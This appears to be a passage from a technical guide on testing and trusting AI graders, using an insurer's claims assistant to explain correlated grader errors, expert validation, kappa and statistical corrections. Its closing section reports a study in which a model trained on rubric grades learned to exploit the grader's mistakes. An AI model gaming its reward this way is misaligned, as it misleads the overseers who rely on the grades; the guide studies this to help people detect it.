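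| Cue | Qwen 72B alone | Qwen 7B, audited by Qwen 72B | Qwen 72B, audited by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people chose B | 83.0% | 83.5% | 88.7% |
| Experts recommend B | 66.5% | 74.0% | 82.8% |
| An irrelevant remark about B | 95.5% | 92.7% | 94.0% |
| The user thinks it is B | 65.5% | 72.5% | 64.0% |

The auditor from another family did better than the same-family auditor on three of the four cues, though the difference on irrelevant remarks could easily be chance. The results also aren't directly comparable, because the same-family auditor reviewed a much smaller model's work.

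GPT-4o may also have done well because it is a capable model, regardless of its family. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), which compared self-review with review by other models, notes that its design can't separate the effect of a reviewer's independence from that of its capability. The results for the first cue are some evidence that combining different models helps. Qwen 72B alone was right 83.0% of the time and GPT-4o alone 81.0%, but together they reached 88.7%.

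When Wang and colleagues paired Qwen 72B with five auditors from other families on each of the four cues, 13 of the 20 combinations were less accurate than Qwen 72B alone. Kimi K2.5 resisted the first cue best when answering alone, at 87.5%, but as an auditor it reduced accuracy to 40.0%. GPT-4o was the best auditor for three cues, and Zhipu AI's GLM-5 was the best for the user's opinion, at 89.0%.

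An organisation should therefore test an auditor on the grader's actual mistakes before relying on it. Wang and colleagues used some labelled questions to choose an auditor for each cue and the rest to test those choices. Accuracy was 88.4% with the chosen auditors, 82.4% when GPT-4o audited everything, and 80.5% with no audit. Their method required knowing in advance which cue each prompt contained. The experiment tested whether a second model resists misleading text, which is different from whether it knows a fact that the first model lacks.

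### Panels of graders

Many organisations try to reduce errors by having several graders vote. If five graders are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority will be right 94% of the time. Correlated errors make the extra votes much less informative. If r is the average correlation between the errors of n graders, then

effective number of independent graders = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

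Averaging the scores of n graders divides the variance of their errors by n if the errors are independent, but by less if they are positively correlated. If each pair of graders has an error correlation of 0.6, five graders reduce the variance only as much as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5, independent graders would. Adding more graders can't raise this number above 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference verdict was the majority view of 100 people. The graders' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine graders equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single grader. Kohli estimated that a majority vote of nine independent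 graders with the same individual strengths would have been right about 94% of the time.

The nine graders all gave the same verdict on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. Keeping only the best grader from each family didn't help, and the effective number of independent graders fell to 1.9. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers.

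Some of the sentences were ambiguous, so a grader that disagreed with most people wasn't always clearly wrong. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine graders counted as only 2.7 independent graders. Human errors were also correlated, but less strongly, with ten people counting as between four and six independent people.

The effective number describes how precisely a panel can estimate an average, so a higher one doesn't always mean that the panel's majority is right more often. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading graders with five small ones and got an effective number of 3.8, compared with 1.4 for a панel of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On RewardBench, the larger panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time and the smaller panel's 93.3%, because the small graders were much weaker. On pairs that tested safety, the larger panel did better, at 71.3%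 compared with 68.0%.

A panel also makes it easy to overstate the evidence. Ten graders that compare two systems on 100 requests produce 1,000 votes but still cover only 100 requests. On one category of RewardBench, treating every vote as independent made the difference between preferred and rejected responses statistically significant in 79% of samples. Counting each request once reduced that to 52%. An organisation should therefore calculate its margin of error from the number of requests.

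Panels can still average out one member's faults, such as a preference for its own model family's wording. To find out how much a panel adds, the organisation needs to compare it with its best single member on about 100 items with trusted verdicts. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* made that comparison on all nine of its collections and found no clear gain from voting.

### Which remedy suits which mistake

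The right remedy depends on why the grader and the graded system make the same mistake. The middle column of this table is a judgment from the evidence above:

| Source of the shared mistake | Would a grader from another family help? | More dependable remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A habit that comes from one developer's training | Often | Another grader, once tests show that it catches the mistake |
| A misleading cue in the text | Sometimes | An auditor tested on that kind of cue |
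| A rule known only to the organisation | No | The source document or a reference answer |
| A false or outdated claim that is common in public text | Rarely | A reference answer that an expert has checked |
| A wrong calculation, date or record | Sometimes | Code or a database lookup |
| A standard that nobody has written down | Rarely | An expert's ruling, then a new line in the rubric |

Using a different model as the grader helps most when checking an answer is easier than producing one. Anyone who knows the rules of Sudoku can check a completed grid, even if they couldn't have solved the puzzle. Lu and colleagues found larger gains from checking on Sudoku, logic and school maths than on questions that depend on factual knowledge. A grader checking a fact from memory needs the same knowledge that the system needed to answer correctly.

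Reference answers address shared mistakes directly, because the grader no longer has to work out the answer itself. Consistent with this, Krumdick and colleagues found that human-written references helped graders most on questions the graders had themselves answered incorrectly. A reference from another model that makes the same mistake would not protect against it.

Tools have a similar limitation when a model decides what they check. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes research in which test suites written by language models mirrored the mistakes of the models that wrote the code. Code can pass such tests and still be wrong, because they may leave out the case it fails on. Tests are more independent if someone who knows the requirement specifies the cases. The grader also has to use its tools well, which the Remote Labor Index agent often failed to do.

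For the customer with the rotten floor, the insurer should attach the clause on gradual leaks, but it first has to discover that its assistant and its grader both get these claims wrong. Claims handlers probably won't see the reply to this customer if they review only replies on which graders disagree or report low confidence, so they should also read a random sample of the replies that every grader passed.

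## Testing the grader against the deployment's experts

A claims handler would have caught the mistake about the rotten floor, because handlers know this insurer's policy. The insurer can find out how far to trust its grader by having handlers mark real replies and comparing their verdicts with the grader's. Suppose they both mark the same 1,000 replies:

| | Handlers pass | Handlers fail | Total |
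|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 873 | 50 | 923 |
| Grader fails | 27 | 50 | 77 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The grader and the handlers agree on 873 + 50 = 923 replies, or 92.3%. A grader that passed every reply would agree with the handlers on 90%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.52. This grader passes half of the unfit replies, but a manager who saw only the 92.3% might well start using it.

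The grader fails 50 of the 100 unfit replies, a catch rate of 50%, and 27 of the 900 fit replies, a false alarm rate of 3%. Of the replies it passes, 5.4% are unfit, compared with 10% of all replies. The grader is therefore useful as a filter in front of a human reviewer, but an insurer that wants almost no customer to receive a promise of payment can't rely on it alone.

### Choosing the experts and the replies

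The experts should be people whose verdict would settle a customer's complaint. For the insurer, these are handlers who deal with such claims every week and who didn't build the assistant or write the grader's prompt. Familiarity with the subject can greatly change the labels. *LLJ Cards*, by Chehbouni and colleagues, cites research in which annotators who knew about gang-related activity disagreed strongly with annotators who didn't.

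The replies should come from real use, because customers leave out details and mention two problems at once, which seldom happens in invented test messages. They should also come from the version of the assistant that the insurer plans to release, and nobody should have used them to tune the grader's prompt.

The number of replies depends mostly on how rare the unfit ones are, since fit replies reveal nothing about the catch rate. With p as the catch rate and n as the number of unfit replies, the 95% margin of error is roughly

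margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The margin is widest when p is 0.5. To keep it within ten percentage points, the insurer needs n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.10², or about 96 unfit replies. If one reply in ten is unfit, finding that many requires marking about 960 replies drawn at random. A random sample of 200 would contain only about 20 unfit replies, and a measured catch rate of 50% would then have a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 72%.

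Splitting a small sample by criterion makes estimates of a grader's agreement even less reliable. In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) tested four small graders of regulatory compliance on 49 cases covering five criteria. Overall agreement ranged from 51.5% to 69.1%, but about ten cases per criterion are too few to show how well a grader applies each criterion.

The insurer can reduce the work by marking more of the replies that are likely to be unfit. Suppose that 2,000 of its last 10,000 replies concern an injury or quote a clause that begins "we will pay", and that these go wrong far more often than the rest:

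| | Risky replies | Other replies |
|---|---|---|
| Replies in use | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Replies that handlers mark | 250 | 400 |
| Replies in use for each one marked | 8 | 20 |
| Unfit replies among those marked | 100 | 10 |
| Unfit replies that the grader fails | 45 | 7 |

In the marked sample, 110 of 650 replies (17%) are unfit, which overstates the problem because the insurer sampled risky replies more heavily. To correct for this, it counts each risky reply 8 times and each other reply 20 times, which gives 100 × 8 + 10 × 20 = 1,000 unfit replies out of 10,000, or 10%. The grader caught 45 of the 100 risky unfit replies and 7 of the 10 others, so its catch rate is (45 × 8 + 7 × 20) / 1,000 = 50%. The margin of error is still about ten points, even though the handlers marked 650 replies instead of 960.

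The insurer has to sample ordinary replies too, because a sample of only risky ones would have missed its mistake about gradual leaks, which involved no injury and no "we will pay" clause. *LLJ Cards* similarly recommends combining a random sample with difficult cases, such as those on which annotators disagree.

### Marking blind and settling disagreements

Two handlers each mark every reply, using the grader's rubric and any records they would normally consult. They shouldn't see the grader's verdicts or each other's. In the business-school study, people accepted nearly all of a grader's scores after seeing its reasoning. Marking 650 replies at two minutes each takes a handler about 22 hours.

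The insurer measures how well the handlers agree with each other before it measures how well the grader agrees with them. Suppose that in the 1,000-reply example both handlers pass 870 replies, both fail 70, and each fails 30 that the other passes. They agree on 94% of replies, with a kappa of 0.67. If their kappa were 0.3, the insurer would have to fix the rubric first, because it would have no stable standard to test the grader against.

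A senior handler then rules on the 60 disputed replies and finds 30 of them unfit, which brings the total number of unfit replies to 100. If each handler had failed 15 of those 30, each caught 85 unfit replies and wrongly failed 15 fit ones. The grader caught 50 and wrongly failed 27. The comparison favours the handlers, because their own verdicts helped decide which replies were unfit, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 35 points. If the two handlers overlook unfit replies independently, they would both have missed only about three more.

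Dropping the disputed replies would be quicker than settling them, but it would remove 30 of the 100 unfit replies from the test. Those 30 are probably among the hardest to judge, so without them the grader would seem more accurate than it is.

Guerdan (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, offers a method for testing graders when an item can have several correct ratings. For example, people may reasonably disagree about whether a long answer is helpful. The usual approach is to assign one correct label to each item and count how often the grader matches it. Guerdan finds that how an organisation collects ratings matters a great deal when more than one rating can be correct.

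Suppose ten handlers read the reply "Your policy covers burst pipes." Three think it must fail because it implies payment. The other seven would accept either verdict, but the form requires them to choose one, and they choose a pass. The majority label is therefore a pass, and a grader that fails the reply counts as wrong, even though all ten handlers would accept a fail. The insurer can avoid this by letting handlers answer "pass", "fail" or "either". It can then report replies marked "either" separately, and someone with authority over the rule can decide how to treat them in future.

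### Running a fixed grader

The insurer should settle every part of the grader before running it on the marked replies, including the model version, prompt, rubric, attached documents, settings and rule for combining criteria. It should also settle the order of the questions, because agreement with the reference verdicts fell by up to 25 percentage points when Dussert reordered the checklist questions. If the insurer changes the prompt after seeing the results, it needs fresh replies for the next test.

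Running the same grader several times shows how much its verdicts vary by chance. Norman and colleagues recommend at least three runs with the randomness setting at zero and caching switched off, because a cache returns the earlier answer. Their study covered 21 graders, three public benchmarks and about 541,000 judgements.

Repeated runs don't reveal position bias. Like Qwen 3 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash was very consistent, with a test-retest score of 0.988, but one position's share of wins was 12.5 percentage points from 50%. Across the 17 graders that took this part of the test, swapping the order of the two answers changed the verdict on an average of 9.9% of pairs from MT-Bench and 17.3% from JudgeBench. An organisation that grades in pairs therefore needs to grade each pair in both orders. The researchers switched off or limited reasoning in several of the models, which might do better with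 full reasoning.

A good result on a public benchmark can't replace the insurer's own test. Eleven of the 21 graders moved by four or more places between benchmarks. MiniMax M2.7 ranked seventeenth on MT-Bench and fifth on JudgeBench, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the top three on all three benchmarks. Some of this movement occurred because the graders were so close on MT-Bench, where their kappas ranged from 0.376 to 0.511. The differences on JudgeBench are more meaningful because kappas there ranged from 0.271 to 0.875, but a grader can do well on JudgeBench and still misjudge what counts as a promise of payment.

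One of the study's main findings is overstated. On MT-Bench, agreement rates were 34 to 41 points higher than kappa, and Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement. However, their agreement rate leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while their kappa uses all three labels. They put chance agreement at about one third. At that level, 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of

(0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.78

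They report chance-corrected agreement of about 0.48. With chance agreement at 0.33, this corresponds to raw agreement of 0.33 + 0.48 × 0.67, or about 65%, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues measured for GPT-4 with ties included. Leaving out ties therefore accounts for roughly 20 of the 37 points between 85% and 0.48, and correcting for chance accounts for the other 17.

Their advice to report kappa is still sound, but kappa and the agreement rate need to cover the same items. The insurer could easily make a similar mistake if its grader can answer "the rubric does not decide". If it drops those replies from the agreement rate, it must also drop them from kappa, and it should report how many there were.

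### Examining the errors

The insurer's 77 disagreements are few enough to read in full, and a useful first step is to sort them by criterion. Suppose 38 of the 50 unfit replies the grader passed imply payment, nine cite the wrong clause and three mishandle an injury. A clearer rule on implied payment, with examples, might then prevent most of these errors. But if only four replies in the sample mishandled an injury, the grader missed three of them, and the insurer needs more such replies to judge how well the grader applies the injury rule.

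Some disagreements will turn out to be the handlers' mistakes. The insurer should correct these and have someone recheck a random sample of replies on which the grader and the handlers agreed, so that the corrections don't all favour the grader.

The table also shows that the grader is too lenient on some replies and too strict on others. It passes only 23 more replies than the handlers do (923 against 900), but they disagree on 77. The grader passes 50 replies that the handlers fail, and fails 27 that they pass. Making it stricter would therefore catch some unfit replies but also fail more fit ones. A stricter setting would be a more promising remedy if the grader had passed every fit reply and half of the unfit ones.

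With several graders, systems and handlers, this is hard to see from a table. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, describe a statistical model from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, that separates the possible causes. For pass-or-fail grades, a version of it could be:

log-odds of a pass = base + grader's leniency + system's quality + grader's bias towards that system + ease of the item

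The log-odds of a pass are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of passing to the chance of failing. On this scale, a leniency of 0.8 raises a 90% chance of passing to 95%, but a 20% chance to 36%. The same leniency therefore distorts grades more for replies that should probably fail. The model gives a range of plausible values for each term, so the insurer can see when there is too little data to tell leniency from bias.

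In one example, Dubois and colleagues measured agreement between graders with Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa but can handle more than two raters. Alpha was below zero, indicating worse agreement than expected by chance, partly because the human graders consistently gave higher scores than the AI graders. Agreement rose substantially once the statistical model removed that constant difference. All the examples in the paper use simulated data, so they show what the method can detect but not how real graders behave. UK AISI's *LLM judges on trial*, a shorter guide to the method, explains that it also works for scores on a scale and for counts of mistakes.

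Statistics computed without expert labels can mislead about a grader's reliability. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) examines three such statistics from the theory of exams. One is KR-20, which measures how consistently a test's items rank the people who take it. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 180 short science answers against ten-item checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct marks were certain. KR-20 was 0.522 for the grader's marks and 0.523 for the correct ones, so a perfect grader would have looked about equally reliable by this measure.

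With K checklist items and an average correlation of r between them, KR-20 is approximately

K × r / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

For ten items and a correlation of 0.098, this gives 0.52. The correlation depends heavily on how much the answers differ in quality. When Zhu kept the grader's error rate at 4.7% and varied only the spread in answer quality, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68.

Zhu recommends calculating any such statistic on the experts' marks too, and reporting wrong passes and wrong fails for each line of the checklist. Those error rates were far more informative about Haiku, which gave credit for 10.4% of the points missing from answers but rejected only 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so rewriting a few lines might have removed many of the errors.

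### Testing with small edits

A sample of real replies may contain too few examples of a particular fault. The insurer can create more by making one small change to each of several replies that handlers have already passed, as Chen and colleagues did with scientific claims. Changing "clause 4.2" to "clause 4.3" should turn a pass into a fail, and so should changing "this may be covered" to "this is covered". Rewording a greeting or turning a paragraph into a list should not change the verdict. The insurer then reports the results for the two kinds of edit separately.

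People have to confirm what each edit does. Chen and colleagues used one model to write the edits and a model from another family to check them, then showed both versions to three annotators without saying which was the original. The annotators confirmed the intended effect for 246 of 288 edits that were supposed to change the verdict. Some supposedly harmless edits also failed this check because the model had padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim.

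The seven graders in the study were mostly small or inexpensive models, and their results varied widely. At settings where each flagged at most 10% of harmless edits, Claude Haiku 4.5 detected 56% of the changes that mattered and Llama 4 Scout detected 9%. On average, the graders detected 44.5% of edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as changing "some" to "all", but only 21% of those that removed a hedge such as "may". Removing a hedge can turn a cautious reply about a claim into a promise, so the insurer should include many of these edits in its test.

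It also helps to check how well a program can predict the handlers' verdicts without understanding the replies. Chen and colleagues tested predictors on public collections using surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting. These predictors were right 55% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. RewardBench kept the preferred answers from being longer than the rejected ones so that graders couldn't score well by favouring long answers. As a result, choosing the shorter answer was right 59.7% of the time.

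Chen and colleagues suggest subtracting the predictor's agreement from the agreement between people, with both corrected for chance. If the insurer's handlers have a kappa of 0.67 with each other and a surface predictor reaches 0.20, the gap is 0.47, which leaves a grader room to show that it responds to content. If the predictor reached 0.50, the grader's own kappa of 0.52 would be very weak evidence that it had applied the rubric.

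### Whether the grader could replace a handler

An organisation may want a yes-or-no answer to whether a grader can take over marking from people. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one person at a time. For each item, it compares how well the grader and the absent person match the verdicts of the others, which gives two figures:

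G = share of items on which the grader matches the others at least as well as the absent person does

P = share of items on which the absent person matches the others at least as well as the grader does

The grader beats that person if G is significantly greater than P − ε. The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of AI grading. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The grader passes if it beats at least half of the people, after correcting for multiple tests.

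Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten collections of human labels. On every collection except MT-Bench, at least one model passed with at least one way of prompting. In one collection, where models rated emotional support for LGBTQ+ teenagers, all six passed on sensitivity, but none passed on four of the other nine qualities. A grader is less likely to pass when people disagree a lot, because the comparison becomes noisy.

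The standard test is unsuitable for the insurer because unfit replies are rare. Suppose a grader passes every reply. A handler can do better than this grader only on the replies that the handler fails, which are about 10% of the total, so P can be at most about 0.10 higher than G. The allowance for experts is 0.20, so this grader would pass the test. The insurer's real grader would pass too, because it can differ from either handler on at most 107 of the 1,000 replies. The insurer would need to use the modified version that Calderon and colleagues offer for unbalanced labels.

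Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, present a successor that handles this example better. It also works when different people have marked different items, as long as each item has at least three human verdicts. The test repeatedly draws a random set of items and three human verdicts for each, replaces one of the three with the grader's, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The grader passes if the fall in alpha is reliably smaller than

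allowance = 0.1 × (1 − alpha among people)

If three of the insurer's handlers agreed with one another as well as the first two did, their alpha would be 0.67 and the allowance about 0.03. Replacing one of them with a grader that passes everything would lower alpha to about 0.30, so that grader would clearly fail the test. If the errors of the insurer's real grader were unrelated to the handlers' errors, using it instead would give an alpha of about 0.52, so it would also fail.

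Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 collections of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, graders passed in 71 of 201 cases. The number rose to 95 when the researchers counted each grader's best result from up to five ways of prompting. That count is somewhat generous because they chose the best prompt on the same items. One collection of images had known right answers. On that collection, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

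About 100 items were often enough, but the insurer should plan for more, because the test needs more items when there are only two possible labels. Omar and colleagues also advise against using the test when alpha among people is below 0.2. In their simulations, a grader that answered at random could pass once alpha fell below 0.1, because replacing one noisy verdict with another made little difference.

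Neither test can show that the handlers are right. If they all wrongly believe the policy excludes gradual leaks, a grader that makes the same mistake will seem a good replacement for any of them.

### Recording the test

A year later, the insurer may have a new assistant and different staff, and someone will ask what the 50% catch rate referred to. *LLJ Cards* sets out 45 questions on five cards for this purpose. The insurer's cards might include these entries:

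| Card | What it records | Insurer's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The task, its risks and the people involved | Replies about home claims; the main risk is an implied promise of payment |
| Evaluation criteria | What counts as good, who decided and what the criteria miss | Three rules that claims handlers approved; tone isn't covered |
| Prototyping | Models and prompts tried, difficult cases and the reason for stopping | Four models and 12 prompts, tuned on 300 earlier replies |
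| Pipeline | Model version, date, prompt, settings, cost and scoring rule | One request per criterion; any fail rejects the reply |
| Evaluation | Test results, limitations, possible harms and plans for retesting | All four cells of the table, errors by criterion and the handlers' agreement with each other |

The prototyping card is easy to neglect, but a reader needs it to check that the insurer didn't choose its prompt on the same replies used in the final test. Chehbouni and colleagues propose the cards but don't test whether they improve evaluations. They also don't set a minimum level of agreement, because the acceptable level depends on the task, so the insurer should write down the lowest catch rate it would accept before it sees the grader's results.

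## Using the grades: corrections, decisions and re-testing

The insurer's test against its claims handlers showed that the grader passes 97% of fit replies and 50% of unfit ones. Whether that is good enough depends on the decision the grades will inform:

| Decision | What the grader has to get right |
|---|---|
| Estimating what share of replies are fit | Its error rates must be known, but individual mistakes can cancel out |
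| Choosing between two versions of the assistant | Its error rates must be about the same for both versions |
| Sending or blocking a single reply | The verdict on that reply |
| Training the assistant on the grades | Verdicts on replies that the assistant hasn't written yet |

Evidence that is good enough for one decision may be of little use for another. The Remote Labor Index agent could help a company choose a model, but it accepted too many projects to show how much paid work the model can do. If the insurer's grader passed 50 unfit replies and failed 50 fit ones, its pass rate would be right even though 100 of its verdicts were wrong.

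### Correcting a pass rate

The grader passed 92.3% of the 1,000 test replies, although only 90% were fit. Its passes include most of the fit replies and some of the unfit ones:

observed rate = true rate × (share of fit passed) + (1 − true rate) × (share of unfit passed)

For the insurer, this is 0.90 × 0.97 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.923. Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − share of unfit passed) / (share of fit passed − share of unfit passed)

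or (0.923 − 0.50) / (0.97 − 0.50) = 0.90. That only recovers what the handlers had already found, but the insurer can also apply the formula to replies that nobody has marked. If the grader passes 90% of next month's replies, the estimate is (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.47, or about 85%. The raw rate has dropped by about two points and the true rate by about five, because the grader passes half of the extra unfit replies.

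Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied it to six chatbots' win rates in public votes, with GPT-4.1-mini as the grader. The correction reduced the bias for all six. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

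The intervals are wide partly because the formula divides by the difference between the two shares. For the insurer, dividing by 0.47 roughly doubles any error in the observed rate. With 10,000 new grades and the 1,000 replies already marked, the margin of error is about 3.2 points. If the handlers marked 1,000 of the new replies instead, their marks alone would give a margin of 1.9 points. The correction is therefore most useful for reusing old marks when new ones are too expensive.

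Lee and colleagues made the same comparison for seven graders on the chatbot votes. For a fixed number of human labels, none of the graders' corrected estimates would have been more precise than an estimate from the labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6's came close. On an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini's corrected estimate was more precise than one from the labels alone.

Reusing old marks is valid only if the grader still passes the same share of fit replies and the same share of unfit replies. The proportion of replies that are fit can change, because the formula estimates it.

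### Adding fresh expert marks

If handlers can mark some of the new replies, the insurer can use prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023 that combines many AI grades with a few expert ones. The experts' marks provide the basic estimate, and the grades adjust it for luck in which replies the experts happened to receive:

estimate = (experts' pass rate on the marked replies) + w × (grader's pass rate on the other replies − grader's pass rate on the marked replies)

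Suppose handlers pass 90% of 1,000 randomly chosen replies, and the grader passes 92.3% of those replies and 92.9% of another 10,000. The replies the handlers marked seem to have been slightly worse than the rest, so the estimate should go up a little. The weight w depends on how closely the grader's verdicts follow the handlers'. Here the best value is about 0.54, which gives 90.0 + 0.54 × (92.9 − 92.3) = 90.3%. If the grader's verdicts were unrelated to the handlers', the weight would be zero and the estimate would stay at 90%.

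Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how many expert labels this can save. With ρ as the correlation between the experts' and the grader's verdicts, counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, each expert label is worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels without the grader, however many AI grades there are. In the insurer's test, both sides passed 87.3% of replies, so

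ρ = (0.873 − 0.90 × 0.923) / √(0.90 × 0.10 × 0.923 × 0.077) = 0.53

and ρ² is 0.28. A thousand handlers' marks are then worth at most about 1,390. In other words, a grader with 92.3% agreement saves the insurer no more than 28% of the marking.

Dorner and colleagues then proved that if the grader is no more accurate than the system it grades, ρ² can't exceed 0.5. Each expert label is then worth at most two, so the grader can save at most half of the labels. For example, if 10 of 100 replies are unfit and the grader also makes 10 mistakes, at best it fails all 10 unfit replies and 10 fit ones. Half of its fails are then wrong, ρ² is 0.44, and each expert label is worth 1.8. If the grader instead passes all 100 replies, it still makes 10 mistakes, but its verdicts contain no information.

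The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The experts and the grader each give one of two verdicts. A similar limit holds for prediction-powered inference when the grader gives probabilities.
- The experts mark a random sample of the outputs that the grader grades.
- The estimate has no systematic error, and the method uses only the verdicts, not the content of the requests.
- The grader's agreement rate with the experts is at least 50% but no higher than the share of outputs that are fit.

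The insurer's case falls just outside the last condition, because 92.3% is higher than 90%, but a more general version of the limit covers it. The grader makes 77 mistakes for every 100 unfit replies, so a label could be worth up to 2 / 0.77, or 2.6. The actual figure of 1.39 is far lower, so the limit should not be read as a forecast. In Dorner and colleagues' tests with pass-or-fail grades, savings of more than half occurred only when leading models graded a much weaker one.

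Larger savings are possible when checking the work is much easier than doing it, as with MKA's detailed expert criteria.

### Comparing two systems

If a grader is equally lenient towards two systems, its leniency doesn't affect which one comes out ahead. But a grader's bias often differs between systems, and a high agreement rate doesn't rule that out. Dorner and colleagues show that with an agreement rate of r, the bias towards each system can be as large as 1 − r in either direction. The insurer's grader is therefore certain to rank two systems correctly only if they differ by more than 2 × (1 − 0.923), or 15.4 points. That is the worst case, but rankings can also be wrong in practice. Llama 3 70B, which was right on 79% of the questions in one benchmark, ranked the ten leading models in a very different order from the true one.

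Correcting the scores can make a comparison worse if the insurer measures the grader's error rates on one system and applies them to both. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the grader, the estimates were:

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
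|---|---|---|
| Raw grades | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction formula, same error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction formula, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate labels | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The raw grades ranked the wrong model higher, and the shared correction made the error much larger, though the result still appeared statistically certain. The grader passed Qwen's right answers 38 percentage points more often than its wrong ones, but for Gemma the difference was only 9 points. Prediction-powered inference ranked the better model higher but overstated its lead.

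Fiedler recommends reporting that difference separately for each system, with a confidence interval, and making a weaker claim if the figures differ. A comparison can still mislead when the figures are similar. On maths questions, where the models were only 0.3 points apart and the grader's error rates looked fairly similar, both the raw grades and the shared correction gave Qwen a statistically significant lead. The insurer should therefore have handlers mark replies from both versions of its assistant before choosing between them, preferably replies to the same customer messages.

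### Releasing or blocking single outputs

None of these corrections can identify which replies are unfit. If the insurer sent every reply that its grader passes, 5.4% of those sent would be unfit. The most direct way to test whether passed replies are safe to send is to have handlers read a random sample of them. If they read 300 and find none unfit, the insurer can be 95% confident that the true share of unfit replies among those passed is below about 1%. With the current grader, they would expect to find about 16 unfit replies.

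*Dear Algo* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of this kind for a grader in live use on Threads, Meta's social network. Users make requests such as "more NBA news", and the grader labels each candidate post as relevant, partly relevant or irrelevant. The strict rule under audit admits only posts labelled relevant. Showing an irrelevant post can lead to repeated unwanted posts, while rejecting a good one mainly reduces choice.

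The team sampled 300 of the 48,876 pairs of requests and posts the system logged over eight days in July 2026. Three people rated each pair without seeing the grader's label, and another person settled disagreements. Four pairs lacked enough evidence to rate. Among the remaining pairs, the grader had labelled 89 posts relevant. People agreed with the grader on 84 of these, or 94.4% (95% interval 88.8% to 98.9%), and rated the other five partly relevant.

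The grader appears to admit about three quarters of relevant posts, when admitted and rejected posts are weighted by their actual numbers. The share in the sample was lower, at 84 of 176, because the team deliberately oversampled posts that the grader had rejected.

The human ratings were less reliable than the headline figure suggests. Before the final ruling, pairs of raters gave the same label 67.7% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.250. A statistical model that adjusted for each rater's strictness estimated that 88.0% of admitted posts were relevant.

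Wang and colleagues clearly state the limits of their audit. It covers public requests and doesn't show that the grader works for private ones, for each type of request, or for posts that combine text with images. It validates one strict label, not the grader's numerical scores or a different cut-off. A separate experiment counted posts scoring at least 0.8, so they don't call its result human-rated precision. They also don't present 94.4% as a pass on a test agreed in advance, because they chose the measure and the threshold after looking at the labels.

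### Training a system on the grades

Suppose the insurer trains its assistant by reinforcement learning and rewards each reply the grader passes. The reply "This is the sort of damage your policy is there for" may be rare at first, but training can make it common if the grader nearly always passes it. Because training moves the assistant towards replies that the grader fails to catch, the 50% catch rate for its earlier replies may no longer apply.

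Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this in medicine and science. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on rubric grades from either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, three leading models from different developers checked the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met.

In medicine, the share of GPT-4o-mini's new credits that all three models rejected rose from 39% at the first check to 65% by the end. In science, it rose from 63% to 75%. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On a separate health benchmark, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini improved until step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

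Most of the exploited errors were simple. The grader credited a criterion with two requirements when the response met only one, treated something unstated as stated, or accepted a related point instead of the right one. The insurer's third criterion invites the first error, because it requires the reply both to refer an injury to staff and to give no view on it. Splitting it in two would make the grader less likely to pass a half-correct reply.

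A stronger grader won't fix gaps in a rubric. Even when the system was trained with the stronger grader, models that graded with the rubric rated its responses above the original system's, while models that graded without the rubric rated the original's higher. Training had made the responses more complete, but less accurate and less concise.

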